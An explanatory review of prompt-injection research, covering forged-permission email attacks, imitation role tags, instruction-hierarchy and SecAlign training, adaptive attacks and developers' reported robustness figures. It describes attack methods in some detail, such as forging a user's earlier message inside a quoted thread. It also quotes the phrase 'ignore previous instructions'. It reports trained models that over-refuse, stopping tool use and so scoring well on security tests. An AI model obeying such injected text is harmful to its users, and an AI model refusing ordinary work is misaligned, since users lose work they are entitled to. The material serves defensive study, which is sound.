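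Fisher presented his tests as a follow-up to this work. Claude Opus 5 ignored an order to print the code word in all six trials where the order arrived in a tool result, and obeyed in all six where he formatted the same text as a user turn. He describes the second version as a real user message, which the model is supposed to obey, so this isn't a successful injection. If anything, it shows that Opus distinguished between the two sources.

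In the more relevant trials, the text stayed inside the tool result, and imitation tags made it look as though a user's message had begun. Opus obeyed in two of six trials with generic tags and in five of six with tags in the format of Llama 3, a model from another company. It never obeyed the same words without the tags. These results agree with those of Ye and colleagues and of ChatInject, but they add little because each condition had only six trials and the request was harmless.

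### Requests that might be legitimate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a model with no role confusion, one that always knew who was speaking, would still not be safe. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent may know that the statement comes from an email, but it also needs to know whether the approval happened. If it ignores every such statement, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

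Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions for sharing it. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. A dental practice may reasonably ask for the insurance number of a patient who is booking a visit, but the same request from a stranger, or about a different person, would be wrong. An attacker can lie about one of these points, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed.

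To test existing detectors, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the email assistant had permission to reply. In the other, it only said that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

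This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the detectors saw only the email and the right response depended on the user's request. An agent asked only for a summary should reply to neither version of the email, while one asked to confirm receipt should reply to both. The test shows that a filter for suspicious wording can't check permissions, a task it wasn't designed for.

The false claim of permission didn't have much effect on the agent either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission and 50% of those that didn't, so most of the unwanted replies came from a general tendency to reply without being asked. SecAlign did worse, at 88% and 85%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training targeted suspicious phrasing, or assumed a simpler setting in which the model should never act on outside text.

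Bespoke emails were far more effective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly replied to under 1% of the original emails. When another copy of Sonnet wrote and revised emails to attack it, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The first email worked in 61%, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted email thread. In one case, Sonnet had identified the original email as a prompt injection, but after the attacker added the forged message, Sonnet reasoned as if the user had really given permission.

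The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that rely on a plausible story may therefore transfer better than the noise-like payloads, which failed almost completely on models from other developers.

The "always" in the paper's title rests on a short proof. If a genuine request and a forged one look identical to the agent, even after every check it can make, it must be equally likely to act on both. An agent that carries out 95% of the genuine requests will therefore carry out 95% of the matching forgeries, and it can carry out fewer forgeries only by also carrying out fewer genuine requests.

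The reasoning is sound, but it applies only where such identical pairs exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish how common they are. Their own email attack isn't an example. The user had asked for a summary, so an agent that sent emails only when the user's request called for it would have resisted every attack. It would still have sent the replies that other users asked for. That rule gets in the way only when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads. Even then, the agent could look for the supposed message in the user's sent folder, or ask the user.

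Clearer instructions also removed much of the ambiguity. In 100 scenarios without an attacker, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to someone outside the organisation, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. In a separate test, experience of the user's normal requests reduced how often Sonnet carried out requests beyond its remit from 30% to 7%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell only from 36% to 25%.

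The proof applies best to claims that the agent can't easily check. A colleague's new email address may be such a claim, if the agent has only the message announcing it. Being better at recognising injections wouldn't help the agent in that case, because a true announcement could contain exactly the same words.

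## What training against injection contributes

To train a model against injection, developers fine-tune it to follow its user's or developer's instructions when other text contains conflicting ones. SecAlign 70B had this training, yet it flagged fewer injections than ordinary Llama, and competitors in Gray Swan's arena often hijacked it. Training protects an agent from bespoke attacks only if the model learns a general rule about whom to obey, rather than just learning to ignore text that resembles its training examples.

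### Ranking instructions by their source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's message, then text from tools. If a web page tells the agent to email the conversation to a stranger, the model should act as though the sentence weren't there.

A model that ignored everything except the system message would be useless, so Wallace and colleagues distinguish lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that don't. A car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

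"The Instruction Hierarchy" teaches a model to follow compatible instructions by splitting requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placing the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. The model is trained to answer as if the developer had sent the whole request. When instructions conflict, it is trained to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text.

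For indirect injection, the researchers started with existing examples of a model browsing the web. They trained a second model to add instructions to the search results, rewarding it whenever it misled the browsing model. They then trained the browsing model to give the same answer it gave before the instructions were added. This training treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting, a simplification the researchers wanted to refine later. Taken literally, that rule would stop an agent from following the steps in a file when its user asks it to.

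The researchers compared the trained model with a GPT-3.5 Turbo that had similar fine-tuning without the hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain in resisting attempts to extract the system message. It also rose against kinds of attack they had left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. But the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks would probably still work on it.

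### Separating the developer's prompt from the data

*StruQ* (2024) changes both the input format and the model. A program in front of the model puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate sections, with reserved tokens marking where each begins. It also deletes those tokens from the outside data so an attacker can't forge a boundary. The researchers then fine-tune a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, using examples in this format. Some examples have an extra instruction in the data section, which the model is trained to ignore.

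This is about as close as a language model gets to a parameterised query, but the model still has to learn not to follow instructions that appear in the data.

StruQ's training minimises −log p(y⁺|x), where x is an input that contains an injection and p(y⁺|x) is the probability that the model gives y⁺, the answer that serves the user. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this formula rewards the right answer but doesn't include the wrong one, which obeys the injection. An image classifier with ten categories must lower the probability of some categories when it raises another. But a language model can write so many different texts that making one more likely may barely affect the probability that it obeys the injection.

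### Training on a right and a wrong answer

SecAlign keeps the separated format and adds a wrong answer to each training example. Chen and colleagues build the examples automatically from a public collection of instructions and answers, so nobody has to write attacks or rate answers by hand. For example, one entry is a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and another is a question about whether dinosaurs exist. A program adds the dinosaur question to the end of the first entry's data section, which gives the attacked input x. The right answer, y⁺, is the Python function, and the wrong answer, y⁻, is "No, dinosaurs are extinct", the correct answer to the second entry.

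About 90% of the examples add the second request plainly, as here. The other 10% first add a fake answer to the user's task, so that the task seems finished.

The training then minimises a preference loss, which measures how far the model is from preferring the right answer:

L = −log σ(β(a − b)), where a = log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) and b = log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. So a measures how much more likely the right answer has become, and b does the same for the wrong answer. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

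Before training, the two copies are identical, so a and b are both zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then makes the Python function about 7 times as likely (a = 2) but doesn't change the probability of the dinosaur answer (b = 0), the loss falls only to 0.60. If training also makes the dinosaur answer about 500 million times less likely (b = −20), the loss falls to 0.11. Factors this large are normal because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. On one Llama model, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of wrong answers to −140, and SecAlign to −300.

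The loss depends only on the difference between a and b, so it can fall a long way when wrong answers become unlikely, even if right answers become no more likely.

### What the first tests found

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In 208 tasks, an attacker tried to make the model print a particular word. An attempt counted as successful if the reply began with that word.

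Without a defence, the best handmade attacks worked more than half the time on each model, and the best optimised ones worked 89% and 97% of the time. StruQ stopped the handmade attacks, but optimised ones still worked 27% and 45% of the time. With SecAlign, the handmade attacks never worked, and the optimised ones worked 1% and 8% of the time. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues concluded that the defence generalises well to unknown attacks, including future ones.

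That was a reasonable hope in 2024, but the test was narrow. The models wrote replies and had no tools to call, and every attack aimed for the same short output. The optimised attacks came mainly from programs such as GCG. In the later AgentDojo experiments, GCG gained nothing from access to the model's weights, so withstanding it is weaker evidence than it seemed.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapted the method for agents. It puts the injected instruction at a random position in the data and has the model itself write both the right and the wrong answers, so that training changes as little else about the model as possible. The 70-billion-parameter model in Gray Swan's arena comes from this work.

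### Later work on the instruction hierarchy

OpenAI reportedly used the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. When Chen and colleagues tested that model with the old "ignore previous instructions" attack, it complied in 1% of attempts. In Rashidi's test, the same model followed 60% of the payloads in the first tool result. The tests differed in tasks as well as wording, but the 1% result alone would have suggested a much more secure agent.

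OpenAI also trained its open model gpt-oss-20b on the hierarchy. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five published attacks on the model in AgentDojo, with 420 cases per attack. The attacks succeeded in 47% of runs. There is no version of the model without the hierarchy training for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't make the model secure against attack text that anyone can copy.

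*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a more detailed hierarchy than earlier work, with five levels. It uses the same kind of preference loss as SecAlign but gives more weight to more serious violations. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules gets more weight than a conflict between two low levels.

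A model can also learn part of the hierarchy without anyone planning it. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data contains many conversations in which the assistant does what the system message asks, so the model learns to trust text labeled as a system message. The paper concludes that the more a model trusts privileged labels, the more an attacker gains if the surrounding software mislabels outside text or lets a forged label through. ChatInject's forged role tags exploited this trust.

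### Adaptive attacks on trained models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally come with reported attack success rates near zero. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the model's weights to choose token changes, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write payloads and reward it according to how the target responds.
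- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising payloads over many generations.
- In human attacks, more than 500 people tried to break the defences in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They didn't limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

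Defences that add instructions to the prompt or filter the input also did badly, with attacks succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and got past each one more than half the time.

Models trained against injection did no better. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case on StruQ's own test, in which the attacker tries to make the model output a fixed phrase. The Meta SecAlign paper reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but a search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Most of the successful reinforcement-learning attacks on trained models impersonated system messages, as Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion would predict.

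The increase from 2% to 96% comes from both better wording and repeated tries. The training may have lengthened the search, but that matters little to an attacker who can run the model privately.

*PISmith* (2026) reached a similar result with a different attack. It trained a language model to attack the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, using only 100 training tasks. On 13 benchmarks without agents, the model's attacks succeeded 87% of the time on the first attempt and essentially every time with ten attempts per case. More varied training tasks raised the first-attempt rate to 99%.

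### Why fixed examples may not be enough

Nasr and colleagues explain these failures by comparing them with earlier research on image classifiers. Training a classifier on a fixed set of manipulated images protected it against those manipulations and not much else. Classifiers gained meaningful protection only when developers searched for new attacks against the current model at each step of training, and even then only against the kind of attack the search could find.

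The analogy largely holds for StruQ and SecAlign, whose training examples come from a few simple patterns. It fits the instruction hierarchy less well because Wallace and colleagues trained a model to write the injections, though they too left more explicit adversarial training for later work.

A defence may still be useful if it stops the attacks that people commonly use. Nasr and colleagues say filters can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, and the same argument applies to training. In tests by He and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the five published attacks succeeded in 13.5% of runs on the ordinary model and 0.8% on the version with Meta SecAlign's training.

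The value of training against injection depends on how many attackers only copy published attacks and on whether the developer knows what the training has achieved. Nasr and colleagues mainly object that a near-zero success rate for published attacks gives a false sense of security. A company that trusts that rate may give its agent access it shouldn't have.

*SecPO* (2026) applies the lesson from image classifiers by rewriting the injections during training. It starts with Meta SecAlign's recipe and 19,157 training pairs. For each injection, a search makes 240 tries at finding the wording that works best on the current version of the model. The researchers also offer the finished set of injections for training other models without the search, but that set stays fixed while those models train.

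### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Companies that sell agents also train them on attacks that automated programs find. He et al. asked whether a program that finds more working attacks produces a better-defended model. They compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train a language model to write payloads and reward it when one works.

Each program attacked a model on 560 combinations of user task and attacker goal from the benchmark AgentDyn. The researchers kept all the payloads that worked and trained the model to resist them in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, it chose its own actions and received a reward only when it completed the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted.

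PISmith looked far stronger than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It broke 69% of the combinations and collected 7,132 payloads, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. Against Llama 3.1 8B the two were almost level, with 1,783 payloads from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer.

He and colleagues then tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in training. One, ChatInject, used fixed payloads. The other two were searches that could try about 250 payloads on each case, and a case counted as broken if any payload worked. The table shows how many cases the most successful of the three attacks broke. The last column is for the researchers' own attack program, part of a system called PIPETTE.

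| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four set-ups, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size. Two of the three differences are only one or two cases, and both are on Llama, where the collections were nearly the same size. The two Qwen set-ups compare a large collection with a much smaller one, but their results point in opposite directions. Even the difference between 19 and 11 cases could be chance (p is about 0.1 if the results are treated as independent).

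The evidence better supports a more cautious conclusion, that training on thousands of extra successful attacks didn't reliably make the model safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, not just how many attacks it found. This advice is sensible, though the evidence for it is still limited.

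He et al. think the attack programs kept repeating themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is finished, it can earn its reward by using the trick on every task. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its program could satisfy the requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

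To measure how varied the attack methods were, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful payload redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to 32 basic strategies, and another model graded from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained the unfamiliar ChatInject payloads. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE, which gives its attack program an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before, reached about 0.6.

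Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the fewest broken cases in all four set-ups, as the explanation predicts. But PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, with 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Training on equally large samples from each collection would do that. Nobody has compared the grading model's ratings of variety with human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

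### How far PIPETTE's protection goes

The full PIPETTE system also changes how the model learns to resist injection. Before each action, the agent checks in its reasoning whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. The second check is useful even if the agent fails to recognise an attack.

PIPETTE also gives the model feedback on individual tokens, since a single reward at the end of a run doesn't show which step went wrong. The researchers know what the attacker wrote during training, so they can calculate how likely each token of the agent's output would be under an instruction to ignore the injection and under an instruction to obey it. Tokens that fit the instruction to ignore it better than the instruction to obey it earn a higher reward.

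On Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks provided most of the protection against ChatInject, cutting the attack success rate from 46% to 3.6%. These additions lowered it further, to 1.4%, but had a larger effect on task completion. Under attack, the agent completed 45% of users' tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning and 58% with the full system.

The next table compares PIPETTE with Meta SecAlign and with SecOPD, a method that trains a model to act on an attacked page as it would on a clean one. The column for published attacks shows the average success rate of five fixed attacks, each run once on 420 cases. The search column shows the result of the more successful of the two searches on the 40 cases.

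| Model | Training | Published attacks | Search | Users' tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.5% | 7 of 40 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.8% | 5 of 40 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 1 of 40 | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 28 of 40 | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 12 of 40 | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2 of 40 | 93% |
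| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction hierarchy only | 47.3% | 37 of 40 | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Hierarchy and PIPETTE | 2.2% | 4 of 40 | 49% |

After PIPETTE's training, published attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on three of the four models He and colleagues tested, including Qwen3-4B (which isn't in the table), and 2.2% of the time on the fourth, gpt-oss-20b.

On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE looked equally good against the published attacks, but the search broke six times as many cases after SecOPD's training as after PIPETTE's.

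The 40 cases are a small and atypical sample. He and colleagues chose cases that published attacks had already broken on an undefended Qwen3-4B, to avoid wasting tries on cases where the agent never reads the payload. The highest rate after PIPETTE's training, 4 of 40, is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 24% on such cases. The difference between 5 and 1 on Llama may be due to chance, but the difference between 12 and 2 on Qwen probably isn't.

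The attackers were also fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the payloads, and its instructions contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. The same search broke only 5 of 40 cases on Meta SecAlign, the defence that Nasr and colleagues broke 96% of the time. The test cases differ, and the size of the model may too, but the gap is a good reason to expect a stronger attacker to do better against PIPETTE too.

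PIPETTE still trains on a fixed set of attacks by the standard of the image-classifier research, because its program collects attacks on the original model before training starts. He and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained model. The training and test benchmarks are also related, since AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. They have no tasks in common, but they share some tools and some of the attackers' goals are similar.

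### When a model stops using its tools

Training can lower the attack success rate by making the agent do less. In the first PIPETTE table, supervised training always left fewer broken cases than reinforcement learning did. But after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B completed only 15% of users' tasks when there was no attack, down from 40% before training, while reinforcement learning on the same attacks left it at 30%. Models with supervised training, He and colleagues suspect, become prone to refusing or giving up whenever harmless data contains something phrased as an order.

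An independent researcher found an extreme case when training small open models with the kind of preference loss SecAlign uses. The preferred responses came from runs in which the model had resisted an injection, and the rejected ones from runs in which it had called the attacker's tool. A model counted as resisting in the test if it didn't call the attacker's tool, and by this measure Mistral Nemo improved by 82 percentage points.

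The researcher then gave the trained model 89 prompts with no injection in them. It called a tool in response to one of them, compared with 65 before the training. The training had made the model nearly useless as an agent, and this had earned it a very good score on the security test.

The same method gave better results with Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted 76 of 90 injections after the training, compared with 20 before. In 73 of those 76 cases it called the tool the user's task required, and in the other three it refused in writing. It also still acted on all 89 clean prompts, though the researcher didn't check whether its actions were correct. Training the model on stock phrases instead of its own runs had hardly helped, and it resisted only 23 injections.

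A third model, from the Qwen family, learned to prefer the right answers in about 90% of its training pairs, but its behaviour in the test barely changed. The agent therefore still has to be run to see whether training worked, even when the training loss is low.

Llama's improvement was smaller on a separate set of injections that used tools and attack techniques missing from its training. It resisted 52% of them, up from 15%.

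## What developers report about their own models

Most of the training experiments used small open-weight models, but many agents run on large closed ones. Outsiders can't see how companies train those models, so much of the evidence about them comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release.

### One test that several developers use

Results from different system cards are rarely comparable, because each developer chooses its own attacks, scenarios and number of attempts. The news site VentureBeat warns against comparing an OpenAI robustness score of 0.963 with an Anthropic attack success rate of 31.5%. The OpenAI score measures resistance to known attacks in one setting, while the Anthropic rate is the share of attempts that succeeded when an attacker adapted to the model in 129 browser environments.

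A benchmark by Gray Swan allows a better comparison. It uses attacks that worked on many models, taken from the company's public competitions. Competitors wrote them as bespoke attacks, but the benchmark replays them unchanged, so a new model faces a fixed set. The version that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. A newer version has about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, report results on it. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

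| Model | Earlier set of attacks | Newer set of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on the newer set, and Opus 5's attack success rate more than doubled. This is probably because Gray Swan had added several hundred recent attacks, although the test conditions also changed slightly. A low score on this benchmark can therefore become outdated within months.

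The comparison between companies is also rough. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic turned off its prompt-injection filters but kept its classifiers for dangerous hacking and biology requests. It also left out any model that contestants had attacked in the contests, because those models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them.

The figures for Google's and Meta's models in the table come from Anthropic's cards. VentureBeat says Google claimed stronger resistance to injection for Gemini 3 without giving a number, and makes a similar complaint about Meta. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* both cover red-team testing that included prompt injection of agents.

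### The same models against a trained attacker

Anthropic also tests coding agents with Shade, citing Nasr and colleagues' warning about fixed sets of known attacks. Shade is an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. Gray Swan trained the original version against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

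Each version made 200 attempts per scenario. The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning. The last column shows the share with the addition of Anthropic's injection filter, which inspects each tool result before the model acts on it.

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19% | 16% |
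| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10% | 87% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3% | 91% | 18% |

In the coding scenarios of Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of hijacking Fable 5.1. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in more than half of its single attempts. Opus 5 looked about three times as secure as Fable 5.1 against the original attacker, but much less secure than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one.

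The filter helped a lot, but not enough to stop a persistent attacker. With the filter on, at least one of the 200 attempts on Fable 5.1 still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast. That attacker practised on the scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a good reason not to treat 57% as a real-world rate, but they don't explain the gap between the two attackers, because both practised on the same scenarios.

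Fable 5.1's weakest area also differs between the fixed benchmark and Shade. On the benchmark, most successful attacks came when the agent operated a computer screen (4.1% within 15 attempts). Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts in its own computer-screen scenarios. The scenarios differ, and Gray Swan's attacker may be weaker on computer screens than on code. Either way, a developer who looked only at the benchmark would probably have worked on the wrong problem first.

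Extended reasoning, which the organisers of Gray Swan's arena had turned off for most models, helped in most of the Anthropic tests described here, but it isn't a dependable defence. In the computer-screen tests, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 was 3.6% without extended reasoning and 0.2% with it. In the coding tests with the stronger attacker, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 85% to 91% with extended reasoning, while the rate against Sonnet 5 fell from 40% to 19%.

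### An older model behind the new one

Many of the attacks on Fable 5.1 never reached it, because Anthropic's classifiers pass requests they flag as possibly dangerous hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so Opus 4.8 must have followed roughly nine in ten of the attacks it received (57/64).

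On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the same arrangement sent to the older model, and in four of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled. Anthropic concluded that the switch didn't make the agent less secure, which was correct for that benchmark. However, a trained attacker showed that the switch could be a serious weakness.

No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2,826 requests, which is impressive but doesn't establish that the model is nearly immune. The classifiers determined which requests it answered, and they may have diverted the most effective attacks because those looked most like hacking. Gray Swan also trained at least the original Shade attacker on earlier Claude models, which would favour attacks that work on a model like Opus 4.8. An attacker trained directly against Fable 5.1 would be a much better test.

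Anthropic has since made the classifiers less sensitive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, though Opus 4.8 still answers the requests that are blocked. If injected text also triggers fewer switches to Opus 4.8, the measured success rate could fall even if Fable 5.2 resists injection no better than Fable 5.1.

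The older model, Opus 4.8, also accounted for most of the failures in Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on newer models in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without added safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Opus 4.8 was handling the request in 20 of those cases, and Opus 5, which takes over blocked biology requests, was handling it in one. No attempts succeeded with the product's strongest safeguards, which combine the injection filter with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

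The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks on the model succeeded in an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios. In the newer test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.1% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. The headline overstated the model's own resistance, although the model with safeguards has held up well against the attacks Anthropic has tried.

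### What the companies train on

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on defending Gemini 2.5 and called Gemini 2.5 Google's most secure model family so far. A Google security blog post (2025) lists adversarial training (training on attacks) as one of several layers of defense. The claim about Gemini 2.5 compares it only with Google's own earlier models. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in Gray Swan's arena.

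OpenAI relies on GPT-Red, the attack model that outperformed human contestants in a replica of that arena. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained it through self-play and rewarded it for finding attacks. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. In principle, this is closer to the training that worked for image classifiers than SecAlign's training on ready-made examples is.

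On OpenAI's indirect-injection tests, which also use GPT-Red, the average attack success rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where people wrote the attacks, the rate fell by about two thirds, from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI's rates are for single attempts and Gray Swan's are for success within 15 attempts, but repetition can't explain so large a difference between the two drops. Astra probably learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than it learned to resist injection in general.

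Results for the smaller GPT-5.6 models support the same conclusion. TechRepublic reports rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna on OpenAI's indirect tests, both slightly better than Sol's. But Anthropic's card, as quoted by Schneier, describes the other GPT-5.6 models as less robust than Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark. The gaps on OpenAI's test are small, but the disagreement suggests that a developer's own attacker can be a poor guide even to which of its own models are more robust.

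OpenAI took half of its jailbreak test prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. It doesn't say it did the same for its injection tests. Doing so would be a simple way to find out how much of the 18-fold drop carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

One test that OpenAI lists under alignment is in effect a bespoke injection test. An agent on a browsing task could find a simulated message board with planted posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI's researchers revised this set-up repeatedly until it produced the behaviour they were looking for. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs, compared with 3.77% on GPT-Red's attacks, while Astra never followed them. Both models almost always found the board, but Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and Astra in 27%. The researchers may have revised the test while watching Sol, which would have made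 it harder for Sol than for Astra, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Training, capability or filters

None of these results isolates the effect of injection training. Astra, for example, differs from Sol in pre-training data, general alignment training and capability, as well as in how much it was trained against GPT-Red. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the injection examples and one without, and attack both in the same way. Wallace and colleagues did roughly this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024.

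Anthropic measures its filter properly, by running the same attacks on the same model with the filter on and off. This comparison helps customers decide whether to turn the filter on, but it doesn't explain why the model resists attacks as well as it does without the filter.

Greater capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sonnet 5 belongs to a cheaper line of models than Opus 5, yet it was far harder to hijack in the coding tests, and attacks on it succeeded less often in the browser test (0.3% versus 2.1%). Part of the coding gap arises because Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests sent to Opus 5 but none of those sent to Sonnet 5. On Gray Swan's earlier set, however, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, and the published results don't explain the reversal.

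### Retired tests

Developers are dropping older injection tests because their models almost always pass them. OpenAI's Astra card retires two test sets from earlier cards, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for this reason. Anthropic used to report results on Agent Red Teaming, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. TechFeed writes that Anthropic switched to the current benchmark after Claude models had nearly saturated the old one.

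This is sensible, but it means no single series of results covers several generations of models. A reader who sees 2.0% for Opus 5 in July and 4.8% in September could easily think the model had got worse.

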